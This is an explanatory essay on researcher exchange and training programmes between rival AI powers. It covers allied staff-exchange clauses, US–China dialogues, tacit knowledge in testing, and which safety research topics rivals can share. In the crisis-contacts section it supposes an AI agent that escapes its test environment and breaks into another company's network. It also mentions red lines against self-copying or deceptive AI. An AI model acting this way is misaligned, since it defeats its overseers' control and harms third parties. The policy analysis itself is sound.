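# Exchange and training programmes for AI researchers across competing countries and companies

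## What these programmes are and what exists at the end of 2026

In an exchange programme for AI researchers, researchers from each side work for a limited time at the other side's institutions. A training programme is a course, fellowship or supervised project that teaches newcomers a research skill. In this field, that mostly means skills in AI safety research, which studies how advanced AI systems fail, how to test them for dangerous abilities and how to keep them under human control. Universities in friendly countries routinely run both kinds of programme. Running them is harder when the country or company that people come from (the sending side) competes with the one that receives them (the host), because someone who learns how a host tests its models may also learn a good deal about how it builds them.

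Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argued in May 2026 that a sweeping US–China framework on AI was unrealistic and that the two countries should focus on specific shared risks. Her proposals included technical exchanges on AI safety evaluation, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety group. "Technical exchanges" could mean visits by researchers or only the sharing of papers.

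As of late November 2026, there is no publicly known programme that places American and Chinese AI safety researchers in each other's laboratories. Contacts between the two countries consist of visits and talks. Allied governments have written staff exchanges into several agreements, with few visible results.

Much of the activity among allies takes place through AI safety institutes, which are government or government-backed bodies that test advanced AI systems and research their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023 and have since renamed them the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test models from companies in their own countries, including for abilities that would help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their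 Own AI Safety Institute*).

Such testing is a standard example of dual-use research, whose results can serve both protective and harmful ends. To find out whether a model can break into a computer network, a tester has to write realistic break-in tasks and then get the best possible performance out of the model. Defenders can use the results to see what to prepare for, but the tasks and the methods of improving the model's performance would also be useful to an attacker.

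Part of the tester's skill is tacit knowledge, which people pass on by working together and find hard to write down. A written protocol can list the tasks and scoring rules, but it is a much worse way to teach a newcomer to notice that a model failed only because the tester had set up its tools badly, or that a surprisingly good score came from a leaked answer. This is a large part of why programmes send a person when a report would be cheaper, and also why a security officer may worry more about the person than about the report.

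### From a short visit to a long stay

The forms of exchange differ in how long a participant stays and in how much of the host's unfinished work the participant sees.

Short visits are the shallowest kind of exchange. In May 2026 a group of AI experts and writers from the United States and Britain spent nine days visiting Chinese AI and robotics companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba Cloud. One of them described the trip in China Chatbot's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. Some technicians were eager to swap technical knowledge, but the people the group met were also trying hard to make a good impression. One of those people told a Beijing newspaper that the exchange was a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas. Visitors on such trips learn what their hosts think and what the hosts want foreigners to believe, but fairly little about how to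 do the work.

A training fellowship lasts weeks or months and puts a newcomer under a mentor. MATS, a programme in Berkeley, California, pairs newcomers to AI safety with established researchers, and the newcomers carry out their own projects. They learn skills this way because the mentor sees their mistakes as they happen. The mentor can also choose a research question that requires no secret information, which makes a fellowship easier to open to citizens of a rival country than a post inside a company.

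In a secondment, a person works temporarily for a host organisation while still employed by their home organisation, then returns with the experience. In 2024, Britain and Canada promised secondments between their AI safety institutes. With no documented posting to cite, that promise is the best available example.

A joint project makes two institutions responsible for one result, but how closely they work together varies. Canada's institute promised its British counterpart a million dollars for joint research, according to BetaKit's *Canada's AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*. Partners can pool money this way without exchanging staff. Two teams that build a test together and run it on the same unreleased model will each see more of the other's methods than most secondees would.

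The most extensive form of exchange is a long stay in a rival's laboratory, where a researcher has a desk and a login for months or years and colleagues no longer treat them as a guest. No such stay between American and Chinese AI developers is on record. The closest parallels are embedded evaluators and the scientists from American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories who worked at each other's sites in the 1990s. Embedded evaluators are outside testers who work inside an AI company with continuing access to its models and training process.

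These programmes differ from diplomacy, although newspapers often report the two together. In official talks, participants speak for their governments and raise their governments' disputes. When American and Chinese officials met in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to four attendees interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, told the same newspaper that Chinese officials tend to see any American proposal for limits as a trap.

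In an unofficial dialogue, which diplomats call Track 2, experts do not speak for their governments and can say more. DailyAI, citing the Financial Times, described two confidential meetings in Geneva in July and October 2023, where people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere discussed AI safety with delegates from Tsinghua University and Chinese state-backed bodies. ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu, which build some of China's main models, did not take part. Delegates at official or unofficial meetings get a better idea of the other side's opinions, but they have little chance to learn its working habits because they do not work on its computers.

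### Staff exchanges among allies

Working exchanges are most likely to be found under agreements between allies, because allies already trust each other with secrets. Most of the relevant agreements involve Britain.

The British and American governments signed a memorandum on AI safety on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's summary, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the two countries' AI safety institutes intend to "explore personnel exchanges" and run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. The subheading of the US Department of Commerce's press release, *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*, lists "expert personnel exchanges" among the ways the institutes will develop shared capabilities, but the body mentions only an intention to explore such exchanges.

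Britain and Canada chose firmer wording seven weeks later. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) says the two countries "will put measures in place to facilitate professional exchanges and secondments". They renewed the partnership nearly two and a half years later, on 13 October 2026, with a weaker commitment. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) describes them as "exploring staff exchanges". The most likely explanation is that the 2024 measures never became a working scheme, though neither government has said so.

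Britain and the United States signed the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology, on 18 September 2025. One line in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* describes plans for "exchanging talent between the Institutes", but the document creates no legal obligations or spending commitments. It takes effect only alongside substantive progress on a separate trade agreement.

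That condition mattered in December 2025, when Washington suspended the deal. British officials attributed the suspension to American demands for trade concessions outside the technology partnership, according to the Washington Examiner's *US pauses 'historic' technology agreement with UK over trade concerns* (2025). Talks resumed in 2026, but Kirkwood (2026), in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*, described the revival in late October as only partial, with Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules still in dispute. The dispute held up the clause on exchanging AI researchers, though it had nothing to do with them.

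A newer agreement between the UK and Australia follows the pattern. It will "open the door to staff exchanges" between the two countries' institutes, according to the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* (May 2026). Two months earlier, when a member of the House of Lords asked about the British institute's global partnerships, the minister named agreements with the United States, Singapore and others but did not mention any postings (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

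No record found so far names anyone whom one of these institutes sent to another under these clauses. This is far from proof that nobody went, since a government can lend an employee to an ally for six months without issuing a press release. Still, governments that announce three or four times that they intend to exchange staff would have good reason to announce when they had done so.

### Whom China could send, and who has visited

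An institute that wanted to exchange staff with China would first need to find a counterpart. China's candidate is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The association has described itself as China's version of an AI safety institute, but Singer and colleagues found it rather different from the British and American institutes.

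CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions and to advise the government. Its leaders say they have the government's support, and Singer and colleagues find this claim credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. As of June 2025 it did no model testing of its own. Several members do, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some of their tests resemble foreign ones, such as checks on whether a model would help a user make dangerous chemicals. Outsiders cannot always tell how good the tests are.

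A British tester seconded to CnAISDA would have to work at one of its members, because the association has no test laboratory of its own. Each member remains independent, so an agreement with the association might not be enough to give the tester access.

Contact in the other direction has so far come from outside government. In October 2026 a delegation from Concordia AI visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff and other employees on China's approach to AI safety. Maxwell (2026) relayed Politico's story about the visit in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area*. Concordia's chief executive, Brian Tse, and Kwan Yee Ng, who runs its international work, said the discussions covered Chinese AI research, safety concerns and the possibility of coordinating a slowdown in developing more powerful systems. Ng recalled that the Americans especially wanted to know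 whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did the same, and how seriously Chinese companies take the risks. The group also met technology companies in New York and Washington and appeared at an invitation-only AI conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted.

The visit shows that an American frontier company will let a Chinese safety group into its building to talk to its engineers at a time of open technological rivalry, but the exchange was limited. Maxwell's account mentions no joint research and no access to OpenAI's models, and the questions that Ng recalled are the kind people ask in an unofficial dialogue. Concordia is a safety organisation and not a developer, so the visitors did not come from a rival laboratory. Such a trip is harder for the staff of Chinese AI companies, partly because China controls their travel.

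### The official track between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have discussed AI intermittently. After the meeting in Switzerland in May 2024, they agreed in Peru that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but by Concordia AI's account they held no further formal discussion of AI risks for two years. During President Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May 2026, the two sides agreed to start an intergovernmental AI dialogue. On 24 September, Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they had just held their first dialogue, presumably the first under the May agreement. On 25 and 26 September the governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a further exchange in November. The channel was not yet working by 16 November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI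 supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), which drew on Reuters. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, according to US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the meeting includes this understanding. No later developments have turned up, and the two presidents are due to meet next in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

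Nothing published from these talks provides for exchanging researchers. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes the two governments' September announcements side by side. The announcements match closely, except that the White House writes "super intelligence" where Beijing writes "AI". Both set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and the incident channel. The two countries also have a general science agreement, but it covers basic research and does not set up an AI exchange.

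Before the Shenzhen talks, Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). This is the nearest opening for an exchange programme between the two countries. Officials can share best practices through documents and a few meetings. But if much of the skill in testing is tacit, documents won't convey all of it, and somebody may then suggest that the testers spend time together.

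Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai wants mutual exchange on model-evaluation methods and on red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. According to Concordia AI's summary, she says China would refuse to be drawn into testing frameworks that the United States had defined alone. That objection would apply to a scheme that brought Chinese trainees to California to learn American methods but sent nobody to China. She also warns against using AI security as a blanket reason to restrict scientific exchange and the movement of talent.

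In mid-November 2026 the United States and nine partner countries, including Britain and Australia, signed a declaration on securing AI supply chains and promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology. Their definition of that technology, as VOA quoted it, includes the "knowledge" that goes into making it. Knowledge that a host shares willingly is not stolen or smuggled, but a British or American institute that proposed to send its testers to Beijing would now have to persuade its own government that it could keep such sharing separate from theft and smuggling.

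## Deciding what the programme is for

An institute that asked its government for permission to send testers to Beijing would have to state the purpose of the visit. Four purposes are specific enough to plan around: spreading safety skills, learning how seriously the other side takes a risk, building working contacts for a crisis, and preparing people to check a future agreement. "Building trust" is too vague, because it does not help anyone decide whom to send, for how long, or when to give up.

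Each purpose depends on a series of steps that must all succeed, so it is useful to identify the one most likely to fail. Suppose a programme depends on four independent steps, three with a 90% chance of success and one with a 30% chance. All four then succeed about 22% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3). Making one of the likelier steps certain raises that figure only to 24%, while doubling the chance of the least likely step raises it to 44%. Organisers control the choice of participants and the timetable, but the step most likely to fail often comes after everyone has gone home.

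### Spreading safety skills

A participant practises a skill beside someone who already has it, such as getting a model to perform at its best before judging it harmless. The participant then goes home, takes a job that uses the skill and teaches it to colleagues. Their institution tests its models better as a result, and someone with authority changes a model or delays its release because of the results.

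This chain is most likely to break just after the participant returns home. CnAISDA, the Chinese association, started out without dedicated staff or a budget, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* A tester who returned to such a body would have nobody to teach. Inviting someone from one of its member organisations that test models, and agreeing beforehand what job that person will do on return, would make more sense. Even then, no host can make another country's developer act on a bad test result.

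### Learning how seriously the other side takes a risk

Some of this is possible without leaving home. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, a research institute in Berkeley, includes public warnings by prominent Chinese figures. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, for instance, told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction. But speeches are easy to give, whereas someone who works in a laboratory for a month can see how many people do safety work there and whether a worrying test result delays anything.

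For this to matter, the visitor has to see ordinary work rather than a tour, interpret it correctly and report it honestly. Officials at home then have to believe the report and act on it, perhaps by adopting a safety measure they had avoided because they assumed the rival would never match it. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) worried about this assumption, because American and Chinese developers might both neglect safety if each expected the other to do so.

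What a visiting researcher sees in one laboratory is weak evidence about a whole country. The host chooses what the visitor sees, and the most careful team in the building may have no influence over the people who decide on releases. Guest and colleagues advised organisers of talks to make sure participants understood the limits of each other's influence, and this advice applies at least as well to visiting researchers.

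Learning how a rival thinks can also come close to spying. In July 2026 Jeannette Chu, a former export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, argued for talks with China because they give Americans "visibility" into its AI work. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that she also mentioned understanding Chinese vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. A Chinese host who read that would show visitors less. A programme with this purpose would do better to agree in advance what participants may report and to give both sides the same access.

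### Building working contacts for a crisis

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University expects governments to find it increasingly hard to tell an AI malfunction from a deliberate attack. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026), she warned that this ambiguity could make a crisis worse. Suppose an American company's AI agent escapes from its test environment and breaks into the network of a company in Shanghai. An engineer there who once spent three months in San Francisco knows whom to call, and she believes her former colleague when he says it was an accident. Both pass the message up, and their governments hold off retaliating while they check.

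The engineer still needs permission to make the call. During the spy balloon incident of 2023, the US defence secretary tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the two militaries' crisis phone line, and the Chinese side did not connect him. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recounted this in the newsletter ChinaTalk in September 2026 as a warning about hotlines for AI incidents. An engineer has far less authority than a defence minister and more to lose by speaking out of turn.

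Personal contacts are therefore useful mainly where governments have already agreed who may talk to whom in an emergency. The incident channel that the US and China announced in September could provide that permission, and former exchange participants would be natural candidates to staff it. But they would need to stay in relevant jobs, and an engineer who changes employer every two years takes the contact to each new job.

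### Preparing people to check a future agreement

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. At a 2024 meeting in Venice, the scientists asked governments, companies and philanthropists to pay for research on verification, or ways to check a claim about an AI system without exposing its secrets. They hoped that states might eventually use these methods to check each other's declarations of large training runs, and they wanted international teams to develop the methods and try to break them. Gardels printed the recommendations in full in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

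An exchange could supply some of those teams. Researchers from both countries would try a method on a harmless model and learn what it can and cannot prove. Their governments would later sign an agreement that relied on the method and appoint these researchers, or people they had taught, as inspectors. The inspectors would get access, and both governments would accept their findings.

Signing a treaty is the step least likely to happen. Kimmel considers treaties unlikely in the near term and describes China as reluctant to offer the transparency that arms control requires. Training inspectors now is therefore a precaution that may never prove useful.

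The programme could still have some benefit before any treaty, because people who have tried to check each other's claims should be better at spotting a promise that nobody can check. In 2015, for example, the United States and China agreed not to conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent" of helping their companies. Neither trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last.

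An organiser has to choose a main purpose because each one requires different participants. Skills spread best through trainees who have years of work ahead of them, while judging a laboratory's seriousness takes someone experienced enough to notice what is missing. A crisis contact needs a stable job close to decision-makers. Future inspectors need to make a long commitment and, above all, have the confidence of both governments. An organiser who promised funders all four purposes would probably choose participants unsuited to any of them.

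### What people have proposed

Most of the proposals are for talks. In *AI Safety, Security, and Stability Among Great Powers* (2019), Imbrie and Kania wrote about military AI in the United States, China and Russia for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They wanted to correct misperceptions, make each side's policies and capabilities more visible to the other, and guard against accidental escalation. They acknowledged that collaborating towards these aims might also help a rival field reliable military AI sooner. CSET's *Great Powers Must Talk to Each Other About AI* (January 2020) suggests that Washington add AI safety to its existing strategic talks with Beijing and Moscow, and perhaps later discuss testing between militaries.

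The IDAIS scientists have asked for rules and institutions. At their first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, they called for "a global network of dedicated AI safety research and governance institutions" and asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety (full text in Center for Human-Compatible AI, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, 2023). In Beijing the following March, they proposed red lines, including a ban on systems that can copy themselves without human approval or deceive their creators (organisers' report, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, 2024). Their 2026 London meeting dealt with AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the result as a call for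 states to coordinate prevention.

Other recent proposals are closer to an exchange, though their wording should be read carefully. Singapore hosted the International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025 and May 2026. Despite its name, it is a meeting where experts discuss research priorities and then publish them (Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026)). Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for subjects the two countries could usefully discuss, and cited American and Soviet cooperation on preventing accidental nuclear detonations as evidence that rivals can do this. Xiao asked for more expert dialogue, channels for reporting major incidents and "joint discussions on AI evaluation and safety testing".

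MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, wanted lasting ties between technical experts in the two countries' government agencies, with frequent contact and regular meetings. They thought the 2024 talks in Geneva failed partly because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Kimmel proposed a working group that would begin with easy information-sharing and move towards closer technical cooperation.

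None of the detailed requests from Oxford, Venice, Xiao, MacCarthy and Schonander or Kimmel includes placing researchers in the other country's institutions, though somebody may well have suggested it elsewhere. These documents support contact between experts, and citing them in favour of an exchange programme overstates their support. Sending people to work abroad needs a separate argument.

### Why not just read the papers?

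The obvious argument against sending researchers on exchanges is that AI researchers already publish a great deal, often together. American and Chinese researchers write more papers with each other than those of any other pair of countries. China overtook Britain as the Americans' main foreign partner in 2017 and has remained so, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), which also covers work on AI safety. If the useful results are already online, visits seem an unnecessary expense.

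The standard reply is that papers leave out tacit knowledge, and the best-documented example comes from physics. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, Collins (2001) studied a measurement that a group at Moscow State University had been reporting for about 20 years and that nobody in the West could repeat. The group had measured the quality factor, or Q, of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibrating crystal loses energy. Physicists cared because crystals with a high Q make good mirrors for gravitational-wave detectors.

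A vibration takes Q × ln 2 ÷ (π × frequency) seconds to fall to half its amplitude. At 40,000 vibrations a second, roughly the frequency in these experiments, the Moscow group's highest Q of 400 million gives about 37 minutes. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow had also tried, but the best Q outside Moscow was about 50 million, which gives less than five minutes.

To measure Q, an experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it ringing with an electric field and measures how quickly the vibration fades. Friction against the thread, a poor clamp or leftover air will drain energy and make Q look too low. It is much harder to overestimate Q by accident. A low reading might therefore mean that the crystal was poor, the experimenter was unskilled or the Russians were wrong. Some Western physicists had begun to suspect that the Russians were wrong.

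In the summer of 1998, members of the Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and a Russian physicist whom Collins calls Checkhov then worked in Glasgow for a week. They got no high readings in either place, but seeing how carefully Checkhov worked convinced the Scots that the Russian results were real. He left behind a piece of sapphire. The Glasgow group spent three weeks on it and tried 20 ways of hanging it, but never got a reading above 20 million. When they wrote to him, he checked his notebooks and told them that this piece was not as good as he had said.

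The Glasgow team continued to trust him. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after another week's work they measured a Q above 100 million, the first time anyone in the West had done so in sapphire. A member of the team later repeated the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

Some of what Checkhov passed on was simple once pointed out. He hung the crystal from a much shorter thread, made of fine silk instead of the steel piano wire the Scots had used. He also spent half as long pumping out the air, since a rougher vacuum was good enough for all but the final runs. The thread needed a little grease, which he sometimes got by running it across the bridge of his nose. The Glasgow physicists said the main thing they learned was patience. They had been accepting a value after a morning of consistent runs, but Checkhov would vary the set-up for days before he believed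 one.

The Russians had in fact published some of this. Their book recommended a fatty film on the thread, with pork fat as the example, and included a diagram of a very short suspension. But no reader could tell how much fat to use, and the short thread looked like a draughtsman's simplification. Collins distinguishes five kinds of knowledge that pass through personal contact:

- tricks that people conceal or that journals have no room for
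- details that one side doesn't think to mention and the other doesn't think to ask about
- things that have to be shown or felt
- habits that work although nobody has noticed that they matter
- abilities, like speaking one's native language, that people exercise without knowing how

He found the first four in the sapphire case, with some overlap, but not the last.

The case is limited evidence for exchange. An Australian group reported an independent replication in July 1999, using a tungsten wire, so it was possible to succeed without visiting Checkhov. Collins blames missing tacit knowledge for only part of the 20-year delay. The faith that kept the Glasgow group going would have done so even if Checkhov had been wrong, which is a concern if visitors are meant to judge a host's honesty. The visits also lasted only about three weeks in total, so they are weak evidence for year-long placements.

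### How far AI safety work resembles the sapphire case

Code and model weights remove several of the obstacles that the physicists faced. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and when a developer releases them openly, anyone can study and modify the model. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) sets out the benefits and risks. Copies of the same weights are identical, whereas two crystals may differ. A complete test script also records settings whose importance its author never noticed, so a file can convey the kind of habits that Checkhov had to demonstrate. A tester in California can download a Chinese model and its published test and run both the same afternoon.

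Chinese testers have a harder time, because they can't reproduce results on American models they have no access to. China's models are almost all open, while the US government was still restricting Anthropic's Mythos 5 to approved American users in July 2026, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. Anthropic had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to an earlier version. A visit would hardly help, because a government that withholds a model from Chinese institutions is unlikely to let a Chinese visitor use it.

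The comparison with sapphire holds up best on judgement. Most mistakes in testing a model for dangerous abilities lead to a low score, which makes the model look harmless, just as most mistakes in measuring a ringing crystal lead to a low Q. The tester has to know how long to keep trying, which is what the Glasgow group meant by patience. The comparison isn't perfect, because leaked answers can inflate a model's score and nothing similar was likely to inflate a Q.

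Some of that judgement could be written down. Collins proposed that experimenters report how many attempts a result first took and how many it still takes, so that others know when to persevere. AI testers could easily do the same for the effort they put into drawing out a model's abilities. They could also share their screens remotely, since they do so much of their work on a computer. In *The Face-to-Face Principle*, Collins, Evans and colleagues argue that remote contact only seems equivalent to meeting in person. Their claim is plausible for building trust, but less plausible for showing someone why a script failed.

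Open code and weights make visits less necessary for AI testers than they were for the Glasgow physicists, but visits can still be useful. An organiser could find out whether one is needed before paying for flights. One team would send the other its paper, code and a record of failed attempts, and the second team would try to reproduce a result. If it got stuck, the two teams would hold a call, and if that didn't work, someone would travel for a week to solve a specific problem.

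### Is exchange only for show?

Many sceptics accept everything above and still think exchange is a mistake. Governments may want contact that leads nowhere because it gives them something to announce at a difficult summit, makes them look like responsible powers or helps them put off binding rules, as Kimmel concedes in setting out the hawks' case. Some hawks add that delay suits China in particular. A photograph of a British tester at a desk in Beijing would serve all these ends and make the host's safety work look more credible, even if the tester never saw anything that mattered.

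While abroad, the tester would also be unavailable to test models at home. Suppose an institute with 20 experienced testers sends two abroad for six months. It loses one person-year of work, or 5% of its annual capacity, plus the time its staff spend supervising the visitors who come in return. That is a serious loss if dangerous models are arriving every few months. The exchange may also harm its participants. Guest and colleagues warned that outsiders could see even attending talks as improper dealing with an adversary, and that this could weaken the influence of people who care about safety.

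The worst risk is that exchange replaces the commitments it is supposed to prepare for. A government that has sent a dozen researchers abroad can tell critics it is already cooperating, which may ease the pressure on it to accept limits on its own companies.

The loss of testing time is the easiest of these problems to reduce. Trainees are less scarce than senior testers, visitors can do useful work for their hosts, and the sapphire visits took only a week each. The two sides can also limit the publicity value by agreeing to announce nothing until there is a joint result, and to publish a list of what each visitor asked to see but could not. A host that wanted only publicity would probably refuse those terms, and it would be useful to learn that before anyone travelled.

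The charge that exchange replaces commitments is harder to answer. MacCarthy and Schonander would reject its premise, since they don't think the talks should aim at binding commitments. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official whom they quote, does want agreements that constrain AI development in China and, modestly, in the United States. He also wants tighter export controls, but says these would not rule out cooperation on safety.

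Western and Soviet scientists met at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, and it is some reassurance that this contact did not prevent the Partial Test Ban Treaty or the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels credits the conferences with influence on both treaties, but he is hardly neutral, as he co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice dialogue. Pugwash is also an imperfect precedent because it held meetings and did not run postings.

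People who have dealt with China disagree more about whether cooperation can work than about whether it is worth having. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people involved in unofficial dialogues to rate twelve possible topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation valuable, but the former officials saw a better than even chance of progress on only two topics, while the others were more hopeful about nearly every topic. He found the respondents mainly through his own contacts, so the numbers are only suggestive. But the former officials' doubts fit the record of cancelled talks and unanswered calls. These doubts apply most to exchanges meant to build crisis contacts or train inspectors, because both depend on governments keeping their commitments. They apply less to training in how to test models, because trainees keep that skill even if relations between the governments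 break down.

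## Choosing research topics that can be shared with a rival

Training in how to test models would survive a diplomatic quarrel better than most exchanges, but testing is also one of the harder subjects to share with a rival, because someone who knows how to draw out a model's best performance can use the same skill to build a better model. Other safety topics carry much less of this risk, so an organiser should choose the topic before looking for participants.

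The most detailed guide to that choice is *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, which Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues wrote in 2025. They describe four ways in which joint safety research could hurt a country that takes part:

- It could push forward what the most advanced AI systems anywhere can do, including harmful things.
- It could help the rival more than the country itself, and so narrow a lead.
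- It could expose secrets from outside AI. Researchers who estimate how much damage an AI cyberattack would do to a country's networks, for instance, need to know how those networks work.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in software that both sides use.

Their abstract combines advancing the frontier and helping a rival into one risk, the advance of dangerous capabilities. Keeping them separate is more useful, because a country that is behind has no lead to lose but still faces the dangers of stronger systems.

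Bucknall and colleagues then rated four areas of research against each risk:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Gives chances to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification mechanisms | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Shared protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
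| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

### Why verification and protocols come out best

Verification means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as a developer's statement that its model learned from one particular dataset, rather than investigating what data the model learned from. The two sides can agree beforehand which claims to check, so in principle neither has to learn anything else. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other's unarmed aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

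Verification still has risks. An inspector who counts the chips in a data centre may also learn how its security works. A partner who helps design the checking method could build in a flaw and later use it to fake compliance. The paper proposes developing the method in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

Protocols are written procedures and agreed good practice, such as a common definition of an AI incident or a rule for what a developer should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They get the lowest risk ratings because the parties mostly write down what they all already know. The main danger is political. Governments and companies have often used international standard-setting to favour themselves, and a badly run process could produce a protocol that suits one side's industry and has little scientific value.

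Shared infrastructure, meaning the computers and software that researchers use, is hard to restrict because it has so many uses. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety experiments could also train a harmful system, though a partner who shares the cluster has a better chance of noticing. Some software raises fewer worries, such as Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed for testing AI models.

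Evaluations, or tests of a model, do not improve it by themselves, but the techniques testers use to find the upper limit of its abilities can. Researchers found, for example, that telling a language model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and some developers later wrote that instruction into their products. Anyone trying to build a dangerous ability can also use a test with a numerical score to measure their progress. Tests about weapons or cyberattacks themselves contain specialist knowledge. Bucknall and colleagues suggest starting with less sensitive subjects, such as whether a model produces false or biased statements.

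The paper concludes that verification and protocols may suit rivals particularly well, but it does not rule out the other two areas. It relies on expert analysis, using historical cases and basic ideas from game theory. It does not measure how much information has leaked from any actual collaboration, and it leaves the benefits of each area for others to study. The ratings are close together. None is worse than moderate, and verification is rated only half a step better than evaluations on three risks and the same on the fourth. Someone who rated one or two risks differently could reasonably reverse that order. All 22 authors work at Western institutions, and a Chinese security officer might worry about quite different secrets.

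Some evidence suggests that Chinese researchers accept the general idea. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities from that year's scientific meeting in Singapore, cites the paper and describes much safety research as an area of mutual interest, like the safety information that rivals Boeing and Airbus share. Its contributors include people from Alibaba, Huawei and the Shanghai AI Lab as well as OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Bucknall and several of his co-authors also contributed to it, so it is not an independent check on the ratings. It is also more permissive than the paper, because it lists some risk evaluations among the suitable subjects.

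A topic should interest both sides as well as carry little risk. Oxford Martin School's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* therefore first identified common ground in more than 40 American and Chinese policy and company documents, then excluded subjects that were too sensitive.

### Whether safer AI makes a rival stronger

Even without leaks, sharing a safety technique that works as intended might leave the giver worse off, because the rival can then do more with its AI. *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security*, a January 2025 commentary from the American policy research institute RAND, makes this argument.

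RAND begins with permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union because an accidental or rogue Soviet launch would also have been a disaster for the United States. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) uses the same example to argue that every side has an incentive to spread solutions to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons. That may not be true of AI safety techniques.

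American officials decided differently about Pakistan because they feared that better control over its weapons would lead it to keep them closer to readiness, raising the overall danger. RAND sees a similar risk with AI and compares safety technology to seatbelts and brakes, which may encourage people to drive faster. More reliable AI could make China a more formidable competitor. China's armed forces might also adopt systems that are safer than before but still unreliable enough to set off a crisis. Or China might rely on AI in so many important places that the effects of an accident would spread beyond its borders.

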